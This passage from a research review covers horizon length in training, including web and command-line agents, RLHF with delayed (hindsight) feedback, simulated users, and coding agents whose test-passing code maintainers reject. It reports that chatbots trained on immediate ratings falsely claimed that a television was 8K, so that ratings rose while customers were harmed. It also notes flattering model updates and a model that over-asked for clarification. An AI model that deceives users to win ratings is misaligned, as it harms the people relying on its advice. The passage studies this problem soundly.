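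One possible remedy is to cover the whole of training with short windows instead of tuning on a single short run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) tested this on 10,000-step training runs in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*. They started the learning rate of Adam, a standard optimiser, close to its best value. Tuning with short windows lowered the rate and worsened the loss, while tuning with windows of 1,000 steps or more raised the rate and improved the loss. Early windows gave a signal to raise the rate a lot, later ones gave a signal to lower it slightly, and the tuner added these signals together. The short windows covered every step of training, but each left out its effect on later windows.

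Long windows caused a different problem, because the gradient used for tuning can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Metz and colleagues smoothed the loss and combined two ways of estimating its gradient. This let them train a small neural network as an optimiser over 10,000-step runs. It was faster than tuned standard optimisers on the kind of problem it was trained for.

Tuning over a few steps can still improve on a poor starting point. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato, 2021) describes a method that typically adjusts settings such as the learning rate every ten batches, looking back over only five steps. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias but report that the method improves results in practice when it starts from randomly chosen settings,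 though it takes two to three times as long as ordinary training. Many random settings are far from the best, so even a biased adjustment can help. Metz and colleagues started near the best learning rate, where the same kind of bias could do more harm.

### Step limits for web agents

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained language-model agents to do tasks on websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps, then tested them with a limit of 30. A step is one action, such as clicking a link or typing. The tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a content-management system. In each round of training, the agent attempted the tasks and then learned to imitate its own successful runs.

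The agent with a limit of 5 improved fastest at first but got worse with more training. In tests, it often stopped too early, with many steps left. The agent with a limit of 20 learned slowly, because at first it associated going back or trying random links with success. On the content-management system, where tasks require exploration, the longer limits gave better results. On the forum, the limit made little difference.

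Most WebArena tasks take about six steps, so a limit of five steps excludes many successful runs. Suppose a careful approach succeeds 80% of the time but takes eight steps, while a hasty one succeeds 30% of the time and takes four. Under the limit, only hasty runs can succeed, so an agent that imitates successful runs never learns the better approach. But a short limit also leaves fewer and shorter runs to learn from, which Shen and colleagues consider its main problem. Separating a bias toward haste from a shortage of data would require training each agent on the same amount of text.

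Shen and colleagues next tried raising the limit during training. One schedule started at 10 steps and added one each round. The other multiplied the initial limit by the round number, up to 30. After ten rounds, agents trained on the first schedule solved 29.5% of the test tasks, and those trained on the second solved 32.25%. This is weak evidence for the faster schedule, since the gap amounts to fewer than two of the 62 test tasks. The schedules also reached different limits, with the slower one at only about 20 steps by the tenth round and the faster one at 30 from the third round on.

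A larger experiment compared the faster schedule with fixed limits, using all 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 throughout | 59.1 | 23.8 |
| 30 throughout | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

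On WebVoyager, an agent trained with a fixed limit of 30 steps did worse than an untrained one. During training, the agent with the 30-step limit soon began to explore aimlessly, while the one with a 10-step limit used fewer and fewer steps. When the limit rose during training, the agent's runs first got shorter, then longer as it learned to search again or go back after a dead end.

The rising limit did not help on every website. Compared with a fixed limit of 10, it raised success on a recipe site from 25.7% to 57.1%, but lowered it on Amazon from 74.1% to 48.3% and on GitHub from 70.9% to 45.2%. The agent sometimes left these sites to use a search engine when the site's own filters would have been enough. WebVoyager has only about 33 tasks per site, so these percentages are uncertain. A longer limit lets the agent do more work on a task, but both benchmarks stop at the agent's answer and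 do not measure what happens afterward.

### How much of a run to imitate

*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) kept the runs the same and varied how much of each one a model learned from. A stronger model had produced about 59,400 runs of command-line work. Dang and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each run, then tested each version eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work.

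| Tokens imitated | Training time (hours) | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10.2 | 78 | 24 | 2 |
| 8K | 21.7 | 97 | 25 | 5 |
| 12K | 35.4 | 111 | 29 | 6 |
| 16K | 50.8 | 110 | 26 | 4 |

Results improved up to 12K tokens. Going from 12K to 16K increased training time by 43%, left the number of successful attempts about the same and reduced the number of tasks solved. The 4K model tended to stop too early, perhaps because the only endings in its training data came from tasks that the stronger model had finished quickly. The 16K model tended to run too long, averaging 12.7 turns in its successful runs, compared with 10.8 for the 12K model.

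Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound on imitation loss, which measures how poorly the trained model predicts the stronger model's actions. Many policies may imitate the first H decisions equally well and then behave differently. The temporal supervision bias, B(H), is how much higher the full-run loss can be for one of these policies than for the best policy overall. With high probability, the trained policy's full-run loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

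B(H) + √2 × Γ × M × √((C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N).

Here N is the number of runs, M is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C(H) measures the complexity of the behaviour in the first H decisions, and Γ bounds how strongly errors in those decisions carry over to the full run. A longer horizon reduces the first term and increases the second. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues' bound on planning loss has the same form.

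The theory is weaker evidence than the experiment. Dang and colleagues assume that B(H) never increases with H, and they cannot measure either term directly. They find that the 12K model predicts full 16K runs better than the 8K model does, and that later parts of a run are harder to predict. But a model can predict actions well and still fail the task. The bound also doesn't identify 12K as the best length or explain why the 16K model keeps going for too long.

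The later tokens became more useful when the model learned in two stages. Dang and colleagues first trained it on 8K tokens from every run, then trained it further on 16K tokens from the runs whose later parts were most probable under the 8K model. When they selected three quarters of the long runs, the final model succeeded in 126 attempts, compared with 110 for the model trained on 16K from the start. When they selected half, it succeeded in 122 and needed 23% less total training time. Selecting the least probable runs instead led to 114 successes with three quarters of the runs and 120 with half, so the choice of runs mattered little when half were used.

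*TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model on its own runs, moving its probabilities for every possible next token toward those of a stronger teacher model. It sets the number of turns automatically, making runs long enough to cover 80% of successful ones. On simulated household tasks, this cut training time from 4.42 to 1.96 hours, while accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.8%.

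The shorter limit did so little harm partly because the teacher gives feedback on every token, so a run that stops early still provides useful training up to that point. Many late turns also came from failed runs in which the student repeated itself. Both models predict repetitive text easily, so the student has little to learn from the difference between them. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues kept the runs long but gave late turns more weight, which raised accuracy to 85.1%. Combining this with the shorter limit gave 86.3% in 1.93 hours. On a multi-step search task, however, full-length runs scored slightly higher after the same number of updates, 47.8% to 47.2%.

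If every run stopped at the current limit, the data would not show when successful runs need more turns. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the student run to the maximum length at regular intervals and use these runs to decide whether to raise the limit.

### Why more turns make updates noisier

The noise that Wei and colleagues measured in longer runs comes partly from how training assigns credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares every action in a run with the same group average, or baseline. The baseline estimates the chance of success at the start of the task, but that chance changes as the agent acts.

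Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success at first and a 10% chance after a failed search, and rewards are 0 or 1. After the failed search, the average squared gap between the reward and a baseline of 0.1 is 0.09. With the original group average of 0.5 as the baseline, it is 0.25, nearly three times as large. With no baseline, it is 0.10, so in this state the group average makes the updates noisier than using no baseline.

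Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the extra variance grows with the square of the difference between the chosen baseline and the best one. In an experiment with a search agent, they found that the gap between the starting baseline and the value of later states could grow as the maximum number of turns increased. A learned critic can track these changes, and they report that training with one remained more stable over long runs, though it was slower because the critic needed time to learn.

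They also state that the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. This cannot hold for a single reward of 0 or 1, whose variance is at most 0.25. The gradient can still become noisier as a run adds actions, or when the policy takes very unlikely ones. The bound by Wei and colleagues, which grows in proportion to the horizon, is a better guide where its conditions hold.

### What happens to a run that hits the limit

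Developers also have to decide how much credit to give unfinished runs. In a hypothetical group of four attempts at the same task, two give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer, and one hits the length limit while it still has an 80% chance of success. The table compares three ways of treating the unfinished run, with the group average as the baseline.

| Treatment of the unfinished run | Credit for each right answer | Credit for the wrong answer | Credit for the unfinished run |
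|---|---|---|---|
| Score it 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Leave it out | +0.33 | −0.67 | None |
| Estimate its value at 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.70 | +0.10 |

A score of 0 gives the promising run the same credit as the wrong answer, so training makes both less likely. This may suit a deployed product with the same limit, since an answer that never arrives doesn't help the user. It is misleading if the limit exists only to save computing time in training.

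Masking an unfinished run, which means leaving it out of the update, avoids this false penalty and made training more stable in DAPO. But an approach that always hits the limit then gets no credit, even if it would always have succeeded with more time. Masking can also encourage stalling, because an agent that is likely to fail can avoid the penalty for failure by running out of time. Shen and colleagues score unfinished runs as 0 and train only on successes, so their method also leaves these runs out of the update.

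Another option is a length penalty, which subtracts more reward as a run approaches the limit. This discourages the agent from hitting the limit but also penalizes long runs that succeed. FrogNano gives half credit when a run solves the task but hits a limit, which rewards the agent's work without estimating what it would do next.

Neither these methods for language models nor the critic that Wei and colleagues use estimates the value of continuing past the limit. Shen and colleagues suggest that value functions might help their agent recover from errors, but they do not test this. Estimating the value of an unfinished run would also require enough runs that continue past the usual limit, so that the critic could learn how often they succeed.

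### Which failures came from the short rollout

The hopper dived because of how the algorithm treated the end of the episode. Once the algorithm estimated the value of what would come after that point, the robot learned to keep hopping, even though the episodes were just as short. The same is true of the grid-world agent that headed for the nearest goal instead of the more valuable one.

The low learning rates came from the short rollout. Progress along the shallow directions barely affected the loss within ten or a hundred steps, so preserving it did little to improve the tuner's objective. Adding an estimate of later losses could correct this, but learning that estimate would first require longer training runs. Checking with 50 extra steps at a decaying rate takes less compute, though it also lengthens the rollout.

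The web agent's failures under a limit of 5 steps may have come both from scoring that gave no value to runs cut off by the limit and from a lack of practice beyond it. A good estimate of those runs' value might have kept some of the better approaches in training, but the agent still would not have practised the later steps. The command-line model that imitated only 4K tokens lacked examples of later work, which no scoring rule could have supplied.

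The web agent with a fixed limit of 30 and the model that imitated 16K tokens from the start saw more of each task but had trouble learning from the longer runs. Both did better when training started with short runs and then lengthened them, so the poor results with long runs are not evidence that the later steps had little value.

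## Experiments that compare immediate ratings with later outcomes

The robots and web agents in the last section stopped at a step limit. Many language models learn partly from people's ratings, and in that training the scored rollout ends when someone gives a rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes responses with high predicted ratings more likely. Raters often have to guess which of two answers is more helpful, because the benefit or harm comes later, when someone buys a recommended television or takes a recommended course.

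### Forecasts that the assistant can influence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two estimates of what a conversation is worth to the user. Suppose the conversation ends at time k and its consequences last for N more steps. The user's utility is

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), summed from t = k to t = k + N,

where s_t is the state of the world, a_t is what the user does and r is how much the user values the result. Foresight value is the average of U over the states that the user believes possible after talking to the assistant. Hindsight value is the average over the states that a separate model of the world considers possible. That model can make its prediction without seeing the conversation.

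In an example with invented numbers, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one that has it is worth 0.8, buying one that lacks it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The listing for the cheapest television doesn't give the resolution, and there is a 30% chance that the television is 8K. Buying it is worth 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.46 on average. If the assistant answers honestly, the shopper buys nothing and gets 0. If the assistant claims that the television is 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure, the foresight value of buying rises to 0.71, but the hindsight value is still −0.46. The false claim therefore gets a higher rating than the honest answer at the end of the conversation, but a lower one after the shopper has unpacked the television.

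Like bootstrapping, the rater's forecast stands in for everything after the cut-off. But while a hopping robot's value function predicts a fall from the robot's physical state in mid-dive, an assistant can raise the rater's forecast through what it says, without changing what will happen, and training rewards it for doing so.

Liang and colleagues also prove a version of the earlier bound on tail value for raters who see N steps of consequences before judging. Ordinary RLHF is the case N = 0. The new bound covers only what happens after the last step the rater sees, so it doesn't account for mistakes in a simulation of the steps before that.

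### A shopping assistant trained on ratings

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the chatbot has a table of three options, with the price and eight features of each. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but cannot see the features and has to ask. The table leaves some features unspecified, so the honest answer is sometimes that the information is missing.

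The true utility of the customer's decision is:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase fails the requirement
- the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid, if the purchase meets it.

In one test conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution, one priced at $1,860 and the other at $1,438. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television for $1,010 and claimed it was 8K, although the table did not specify its resolution.

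A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, made its decisions and chose the shop with the better service. For ordinary training, it chose straight after the conversations, while for hindsight training it first learned the simulated outcome of its decisions. Partial hindsight gave it only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the purchase met the requirement, and oracle hindsight gave it full information. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons per setting to train the chatbots, which were versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

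The study used two training methods. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the model writes new responses throughout training and a reward model scores them. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the model learns directly from the fixed set of comparisons. The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Method | Satisfaction | True utility |
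|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell. Since a purchase can't score below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that failed their requirement, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together. Llama-3-8B showed the same contrast in the restaurant and course settings.

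PPO did more damage than DPO when the feedback was immediate, and the difference in true utility was statistically significant. This may be because a model trained with PPO keeps generating new responses and so finds more ways to get high ratings, though the two methods also differ in other respects. Some of the damage spread beyond shopping. On a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise made-up answers to questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after ordinary training on the shopping task, compared with 58% after hindsight training.

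### What human shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten of the shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while non-buyers learned nothing new. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

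| | Immediate training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings are no help in choosing between the chatbots. They differ by 0.05, which is about a third of the standard error of that difference with 100 people in each group, while the second ratings differ by more than a full point. People's first ratings correlated with the true utility of their decisions for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the other one. A developer who had checked satisfaction ratings against outcomes on an honest chatbot could therefore have trusted the ratings and then made them useless by training on them.

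The outcomes were mild and hypothetical. Participants didn't spend their own money or live with a television, and the chatbots gave prewritten answers. The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes.

A separate check compared the simulated customer, a language model, with people. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each chose between two shops, and the majority's choice matched the model's in all ten. This is weak evidence of perfect agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would match all ten about once in 20 tries.

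### Why a rough simulator can be enough

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can improve feedback even when the simulator makes mistakes. If the simulator never reads the chatbot's claims, they can't affect its prediction, even if they change what the customer believes. In the invented example, if the simulator gets the resolution wrong at random 20% of the time, the false claim scores −0.32 on average instead of −0.46, which is still worse than the 0 for an honest answer.

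They tested this by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate feedback. The smaller model predicted outcomes less accurately, but using it still produced most of the improvement over immediate feedback.

The argument fails when the simulator's errors follow a pattern. If the simulator in the example treated every unspecified television as 8K, the false claim would receive the full 0.8. The chatbot cannot persuade this simulator, but it can still steer customers toward the products that the simulator overrates. More training would make the problem worse, as when a planner chooses the plan that its model overestimates most.

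Outcomes that the simulator leaves out cause a different failure. In one of Liang and colleagues' test conversations, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualified, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight described the $950 one as the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. With partial hindsight, the customer learned that the racks were adjustable but not that a cheaper dishwasher had them too, and so had no reason to complain. The evaluator's rating also depends on the conversation, not only the outcome, so flattery can still raise it somewhat.

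Shopping is easy to simulate because a product either meets the requirement or doesn't. Liang and colleagues expect that decisions with several stages, where one consequence leads to another, will need more elaborate simulations.

### Simulating the rest of a conversation

A rating of a single response also leaves out the rest of the conversation. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes the function at once and guesses that the user wants common words removed. The paper's model asks about such choices first. A judge that scores helpfulness rates the immediate answer higher, although the code is wrong for this user.

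Wu, Galley and colleagues therefore score each response by how the conversation might continue. The multiturn-aware reward for the model's response at turn j is

MR(m_j) = E[R*(t_1:j ∪ t_f | g)], with t_f drawn from P(t_f | t_1:j).

Here m_j is the response, t_1:j is the conversation up to and including it, t_f is a simulated continuation and g is the user's goal. R* scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, then subtracting a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user and is given the goal.

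Running every continuation to its end would take too much computation, so they limit each one to w further turns. They compared w = 1, 2 and 3 with immediate rewards, including one that combines the same ingredients but looks no turns ahead. On a document-writing task, looking ahead produced better documents with less text and more interaction. Longer windows generally helped, but they favoured w = 2 as a compromise between performance and computation. In the text-file example, a reward for correct code alone gave both first responses 0, because one was wrong and the other asked a clarifying question before answering. With two or three simulated turns, the clarifying question scored much higher.

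The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks with simulated users. The table compares the version trained with online DPO to the original model and to a version prompted to ask questions.

| | Similarity to target document (BLEU) | Code that passes tests (%) | Correct maths answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
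| Trained with multiturn-aware reward | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

Wu, Galley and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best baseline, though the absolute gains over the prompted model are between 1.8 and 4 points. The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of unambiguous questions, it answered directly 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the original model. On ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification 53% of the time, up from 16%.

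In a study, 201 people each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of the three models. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the other two rose. Some users of the trained model complained that it asked for information they had already given.

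This study shows that people liked the trained model, but not how much looking ahead contributed. The other models had no additional training, and a model trained on the same tasks with immediate rewards might also have beaten them. The ablation isolates the effect of looking ahead, but only with simulated users. Both evaluations end when the document is finished, before the writer publishes it or sends it to anyone.

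### When simulated users are a poor substitute

The value of simulated turns depends on how much the simulated user resembles a real one. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to act like a user. Another was the same model after further training on real users' messages to chatbots. Each training conversation lasted up to five user turns, enough to cover 91% of the real conversations in their data, and language models scored each conversation at the end.

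They then had 283 people compare the assistants. The one trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so the training had no measurable effect. The one trained with the simulator based on real users won 58.1%. On a benchmark of real requests, making the simulator larger clearly improved results only when it was based on real users.

Liang and colleagues succeeded with a small, inaccurate simulator, but it predicted whether a purchase met a stated requirement, whereas Suh and colleagues' simulators had to predict how a person would react. Role-playing models are too cooperative and write requests that are too well organised, and training can exploit this consistent bias. Wu, Galley and colleagues also had a model, GPT-4o-mini, play the user, yet their assistant did well with real people. Their tasks had reference answers to score against, and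 their assistant learned to ask questions, which may transfer better to real users than habits learned in open-ended chat.

Training on longer rollouts also requires a reward model that can score them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that the usual preference datasets mostly compare single responses or conversations that differ only in the last turn. They generated pairs of conversations in which one was worse throughout, and added 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary comparisons. Assistants that used the resulting reward model to choose their responses produced better three-turn conversations, according to Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the added conversations, so the improvement may only reflect a closer match to its own standard of quality.

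*MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models work together better when they have more turns to talk. Pairs of models received private information, such as different pictures, that they had to combine to solve a task. Each player could write 128 tokens in total, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Extra turns should never hurt, because a pair could always split the messages from a two-turn conversation into smaller pieces. In most cases, though, performance stayed flat or fell as turns were added, partly because the models stopped too early. In one picture-matching game, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average. The study tested only finished models, but a developer who extends training conversations could find that models like these leave the extra turns unused.

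### Asking the same person again

Simulations avoid waiting, but researchers still need to measure how people's judgements change in ordinary use. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues built a browser extension to do this. It detects conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and homework, and prompts the user for a rating. If an email with the same topic and similar wording appears later, such as a booking confirmation, the extension shows the original conversation and prompts for a new rating.

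Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 recorded conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The table shows how the second rating differed from the first.

| Quality rated | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Only the change in trust was statistically significant, at p = 0.045. With five independent tests, there is more than a one-in-five chance that at least one would reach 0.05 by luck. The analysis also seems to be based on very few people. Clarity fell 29 times and never rose. If those changes were independent, the p-value would be far below 0.001, but Gebreegziabher and colleagues report 0.068, which suggests that they compared averages for each participant.

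Some of the decline could also be statistical, because a rating near the top of a five-point scale has little room to rise, and unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison group that gave second ratings without a related email. It is better evidence that developers can collect delayed judgements than that these judgements are usually lower than the first ones.

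Gebreegziabher and colleagues conclude that participants changed their ratings mainly because they had checked or used the answers, rather than because time had passed. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe, needed a video to make sense of it and found the meal disappointing. A third consulted several papers after a conversation, then rated the conversation as more relevant and accurate than before.

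Even an informed later judgement may not be the right target. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's Claude gave more approval than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Some users later regretted sending messages the model had drafted. This pattern resembles OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the ratings could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case collecting them later would not change them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers must state whose welfare they are optimising and over what period, since neither the first reaction nor any single later one is enough to define the target.

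### Whether the delay is the cause

Hindsight changes both when people judge and what they know. In the shopping study, only the second change mattered much, because the two ratings were minutes apart and the television's resolution had been in the table since before the conversation began. A rater with access to that table could have marked the false claim as false immediately. Liang and colleagues' human study shows that people judge better once they know the facts, but no group received the facts before the first rating, so the study cannot show that judging later is better in itself.

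Giving raters full information immediately could have worked better than giving them partial hindsight. The claim that only the $950 dishwasher had adjustable racks was false. A rater with the table would have caught the error, which a customer who learned only about their own purchase could not detect.

Lang and colleagues studied a problem in which raters cannot observe everything an assistant does and the assistant learns to hide its failures. Liang and colleagues distinguish their own problem from this one. In their theory, the user's utility depends on what the user does after the interaction, whereas in the earlier work it depends only on the interaction itself. The distinction makes sense for decisions with long-term consequences. But in Liang and colleagues' shopping task, the rater mispredicts the outcome because the product's features are hidden, so this kind of experiment cannot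 separate the two problems.

Fact-checking before the rating can still miss misleading advice. An assistant could make only true statements about a television but emphasise them in a way that leads the customer to buy the wrong one. A rater who checks each statement would find nothing wrong unless they also saw the purchase. To show it, the rollout would only have to continue until the customer decides, perhaps a minute later, rather than through months of use.

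Wu, Galley and colleagues' ablation is a better test of the horizon's effect. Their immediate and multiturn rewards used the same reference document and ingredients but differed in how many future turns they included. The longer horizon helped even though the scorer already knew the goal. The immediate score could not include the user's reply to a clarifying question because the user had not yet given it. A scorer that could estimate the value of a good question might have done as well without any simulated turns, just as a good value function let the hopper train on short episodes.

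Newer training methods try to provide such information during the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulated users that evaluate the assistant after every turn. *MIMESIS* (2026) turns the simulated user's thoughts and reactions into notes for supervising individual responses during training, while the assistant sees only the public conversation. Both methods provide more information about the user without a longer wait, but the quality of that information is limited by the quality of the simulator.

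An experiment could separate the effect of information from the effect of delay by dividing users into four groups. Two groups would rate the assistant immediately and two a few days later. In each pair, one group would receive independently checked facts before rating. If the early raters with checked facts agreed with the late raters, developers could pay for fact-checking and keep their rollouts short. Such agreement seems likely for the shopping task, and for the workplace policy if it had already been repealed when ChatGPT described it. It seems less likely for the recipe, since even an expert reading it might not have predicted how the meal would taste to that person. It is harder still to judge whether an online course will lead to a job, because the outcome isn't known when the conversation ends. The developer has to wait for the outcome or predict it from a surrogate, a short-run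 measurement whose link to the long-run outcome needs separate evidence.

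## Tests of what happens after an agent's task is finished

Researchers can observe some of the later outcome of a coding task soon after it ends, by giving the finished work to a reviewer or asking for the next feature.

Coding is another clear example of how a score can miss later value. A script typically runs the tests only once, when the agent submits its change. The result becomes the reward in training, and benchmarks score finished models in much the same way. A habit that makes code harder to review, extend or repair therefore lowers neither the reward nor the benchmark score if the code still passes the tests.

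The studies below measure some of the problems that remain after an already-trained agent finishes a task. Unlike the experiments with step limits, none varies the length of training rollouts, so they can show that code has problems its tests missed, but not that short training rollouts caused them.

### What maintainers would refuse to merge

When a contributor submits a change, called a pull request, to an open-source project, a maintainer either merges it or asks for revisions. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often agents' work would pass this review.

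The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's page of the same name. METR recruited four maintainers from these projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

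The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in their standards, so even good work can be rejected. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Merge rates were on average 34.9 percentage points below the share of changes that passed the tests before this adjustment, and 24.2 points below it afterward, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

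The adjustment is approximate because it allows for good changes that reviewers reject by chance, but not for poor ones they accept. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large. METR told reviewers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' work easier to accept and would tend to make the gap too small.

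METR also assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that failed the benchmark's tests. When maintainers reviewed 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, they found valid work on only one issue. However, this sample is small, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark flawed.

The maintainer chose a main reason for each refusal: the change didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The news site The Decoder pointed out that many refusals were for basic functional errors, not only for style. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

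Functional errors and broken code are already present when the agent submits its work. More tests at that point could catch many of them, so they are not evidence for longer rollouts. Complaints about quality are partly predictions, because verbose code may work perfectly today but a maintainer objects that someone will have to read and change it later. The maintainer is estimating later consequences, as a learned value function does when a rollout is cut off. However, METR did not follow the rejected changes to see whether they would have caused problems.

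METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise after feedback. Better prompts might also fix many of the quality problems. If one comment and a quick revision are enough, a refusal to merge does little harm beyond taking up the maintainer's time.

The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and provides little evidence about how newer ones would perform. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

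METR does not appear to have repeated the study with newer models. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark that the coding-agent company Cognition released in June 2026. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spent over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would merge. Grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by the maintainers (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Cognition's best result on the hardest subset was 13.4%, for Claude Opus 4.8, according to a blog post about the release (Hyrax, 2026). This figure is not comparable with METR's, because it covers only the hardest tasks and Cognition designed the benchmark itself. But FrontierCode shows that developers can score much of what maintainers care about when the agent submits its work, without running the agent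 any longer.

Real merge decisions are a poor replacement for these reviews. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 1,105 performance fixes by coding agents, of which projects accepted between 53% and 69% each month from May 2025. It reports that, for three of the agents, the person who ran the agent also merged the change in 81% to 95% of accepted cases. One project owner merged a 19-line fix four minutes after opening it, without a comment. Field data on developers' speed also have problems, and METR (2026) calls its own latest measurements unreliable.

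### Agents that extend their own code

A reviewer sees a change once, but a poor design may not cause problems until several features later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making agents extend their own earlier code. It contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its code from the previous one, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

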